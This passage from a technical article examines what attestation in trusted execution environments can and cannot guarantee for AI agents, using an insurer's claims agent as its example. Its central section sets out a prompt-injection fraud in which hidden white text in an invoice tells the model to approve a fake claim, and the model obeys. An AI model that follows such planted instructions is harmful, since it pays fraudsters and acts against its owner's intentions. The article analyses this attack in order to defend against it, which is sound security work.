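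The filter worked less well, recognising only 54% of the unsafe messages in a set of real chat messages, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Even a perfect proof that this filter ran therefore does not show that it caught the unsafe messages, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety. They add that an unmeasured agent able to run commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter, and suggest that the developer load only text, such as a prompt, into that area.

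*Attestation is All You Need* goes further and attests behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, and looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. For the insurer, this would mean a signed statement that the agent looked up one policy and made one payment. An auditor would find this useful, but the payment system can enforce the same limits before the money moves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still lists run-time attestation of agents' actions as an open gap, with random outputs, large memory needs and streamed replies as engineering obstacles.

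### One measurement, several agents

Even a complete measurement identifies only the software, but the insurer wants to know which agent acted. Two copies of the claims agent have the same measurement, just as they have the same SPIFFE name. In Jin and colleagues' design, even two different agents can have the same measurement, because the hardware measures only the program around them.

*Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in a single confidential virtual machine and combines their individual measurements into one attested identity. This identity shows which agents were present, but not which of them approved a particular action. To find that out, a verifier still needs a separate key or a signed request number for each agent.

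A measurement is also meaningless to anyone who doesn't know the software behind it. Suppose a repair firm receives an order from the insurer's agent with a valid report. The firm can see the hash and signature but not the insurer's private code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation alone can't convince an outsider that hidden code has any particular property. It suggests that a language model inside a TEE could read the private code and publish a score tied to the code's hash. A developer could presumably hide instructions to the auditing model in the code, as a claimant can in an invoice. For a carpet order, the firm would do better to rely on a contract that makes the insurer pay for whatever its agent orders.

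### A fraud that passes every check

In the best case for the insurer, the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with it, and the attestation report is fresh and belongs to this connection. Omega-style measurements cover the model, the instructions and the tools, and only one agent runs in the virtual machine.

A policyholder claims 480 dollars for a carpet that never existed. White text in the invoice tells the model that a handler has already inspected the damage and that it should approve the claim. The model obeys. The checks then run as follows:

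- The issuer finds that the report is valid and renews the certificate.
- The payment system accepts the certificate and the delegated token, which names Maria and the claims agent.
- The amount is below 500 dollars, and nobody has yet paid this claim.
- The money goes to the bank account on the policy, which belongs to the fraudster.
- The signed record of the run correctly links this invoice, this model and this approval.

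Nothing in this list has malfunctioned, and encryption even ensured that the hidden instruction reached the model unaltered. The agent is the approved one, but it sometimes follows instructions hidden in invoices like this. A larger or better measurement wouldn't change the outcome, because the agent is supposed to read the invoice and nobody can approve the invoice's hash in advance.

Attestation does help the insurer afterwards. If the record is sound, an investigator can rule out an altered program or a substituted model and start with the invoice. Attestation can also make test results more useful. If the insurer tested this configuration against hidden instructions and 0.5% of the attempts succeeded, the lowest rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attested measurement would show that the same configuration is now handling claims. The 0.5% figure should then still apply to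 similar attacks. The agent would still approve about one such invoice in 200, and the rate could be higher or lower for invoices written differently.

To stop the payment, the insurer needs evidence from someone other than the claimant. The agent's code could require confirmation from the repair firm, using contact details that don't come from the invoice. A handler could review a random sample of small claims before payment, and a limit per policyholder would stop anyone from repeating the trick every week.

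### Guarantees and the controls that complete them

| Property | Does a TEE assure it? | On what assumption | Other control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's staff can't read claims or keys in memory | Yes, against attacks through software | Firmware without known flaws, and nobody with an interposer | A provider whose physical security the insurer trusts |
| Approved software started | Yes | The chip's signing keys are secret and every start-up input is measured | A verifier under the insurer's control that refuses chips with known breaks |
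| The report is recent | Yes | The verifier chose the nonce and checks it | Short-lived certificates |
| The report belongs to this connection | Only if it is tied to the connection's key | The private key hasn't leaked | Attestation of each session |
| The machine is in the expected data centre | No | None | A signed certificate or list of processor numbers |
| The GPU is attached to this virtual machine | With joint evidence | The processor's report is genuine | One check that covers both reports |
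| Timing reveals nothing to neighbours or the host | No | None | A dedicated GPU and separate prompt caches |
| The software is still unaltered hours later | No | None | Monitoring inside the virtual machine, and regular restarts from a clean image |
| The approved model and instructions are in use | Only if the platform measures them | The software that measures them is sound | Signed releases, with new tests for each model |
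| A particular agent acted | No, if agents share a measurement or a machine | None | A separate key for each agent, and signed request numbers |
| The agent followed its owner's intentions | No | None | Limits on tools, amounts and accounts that the payment system enforces |
| The claim is genuine | No | None | Independent evidence and human review |
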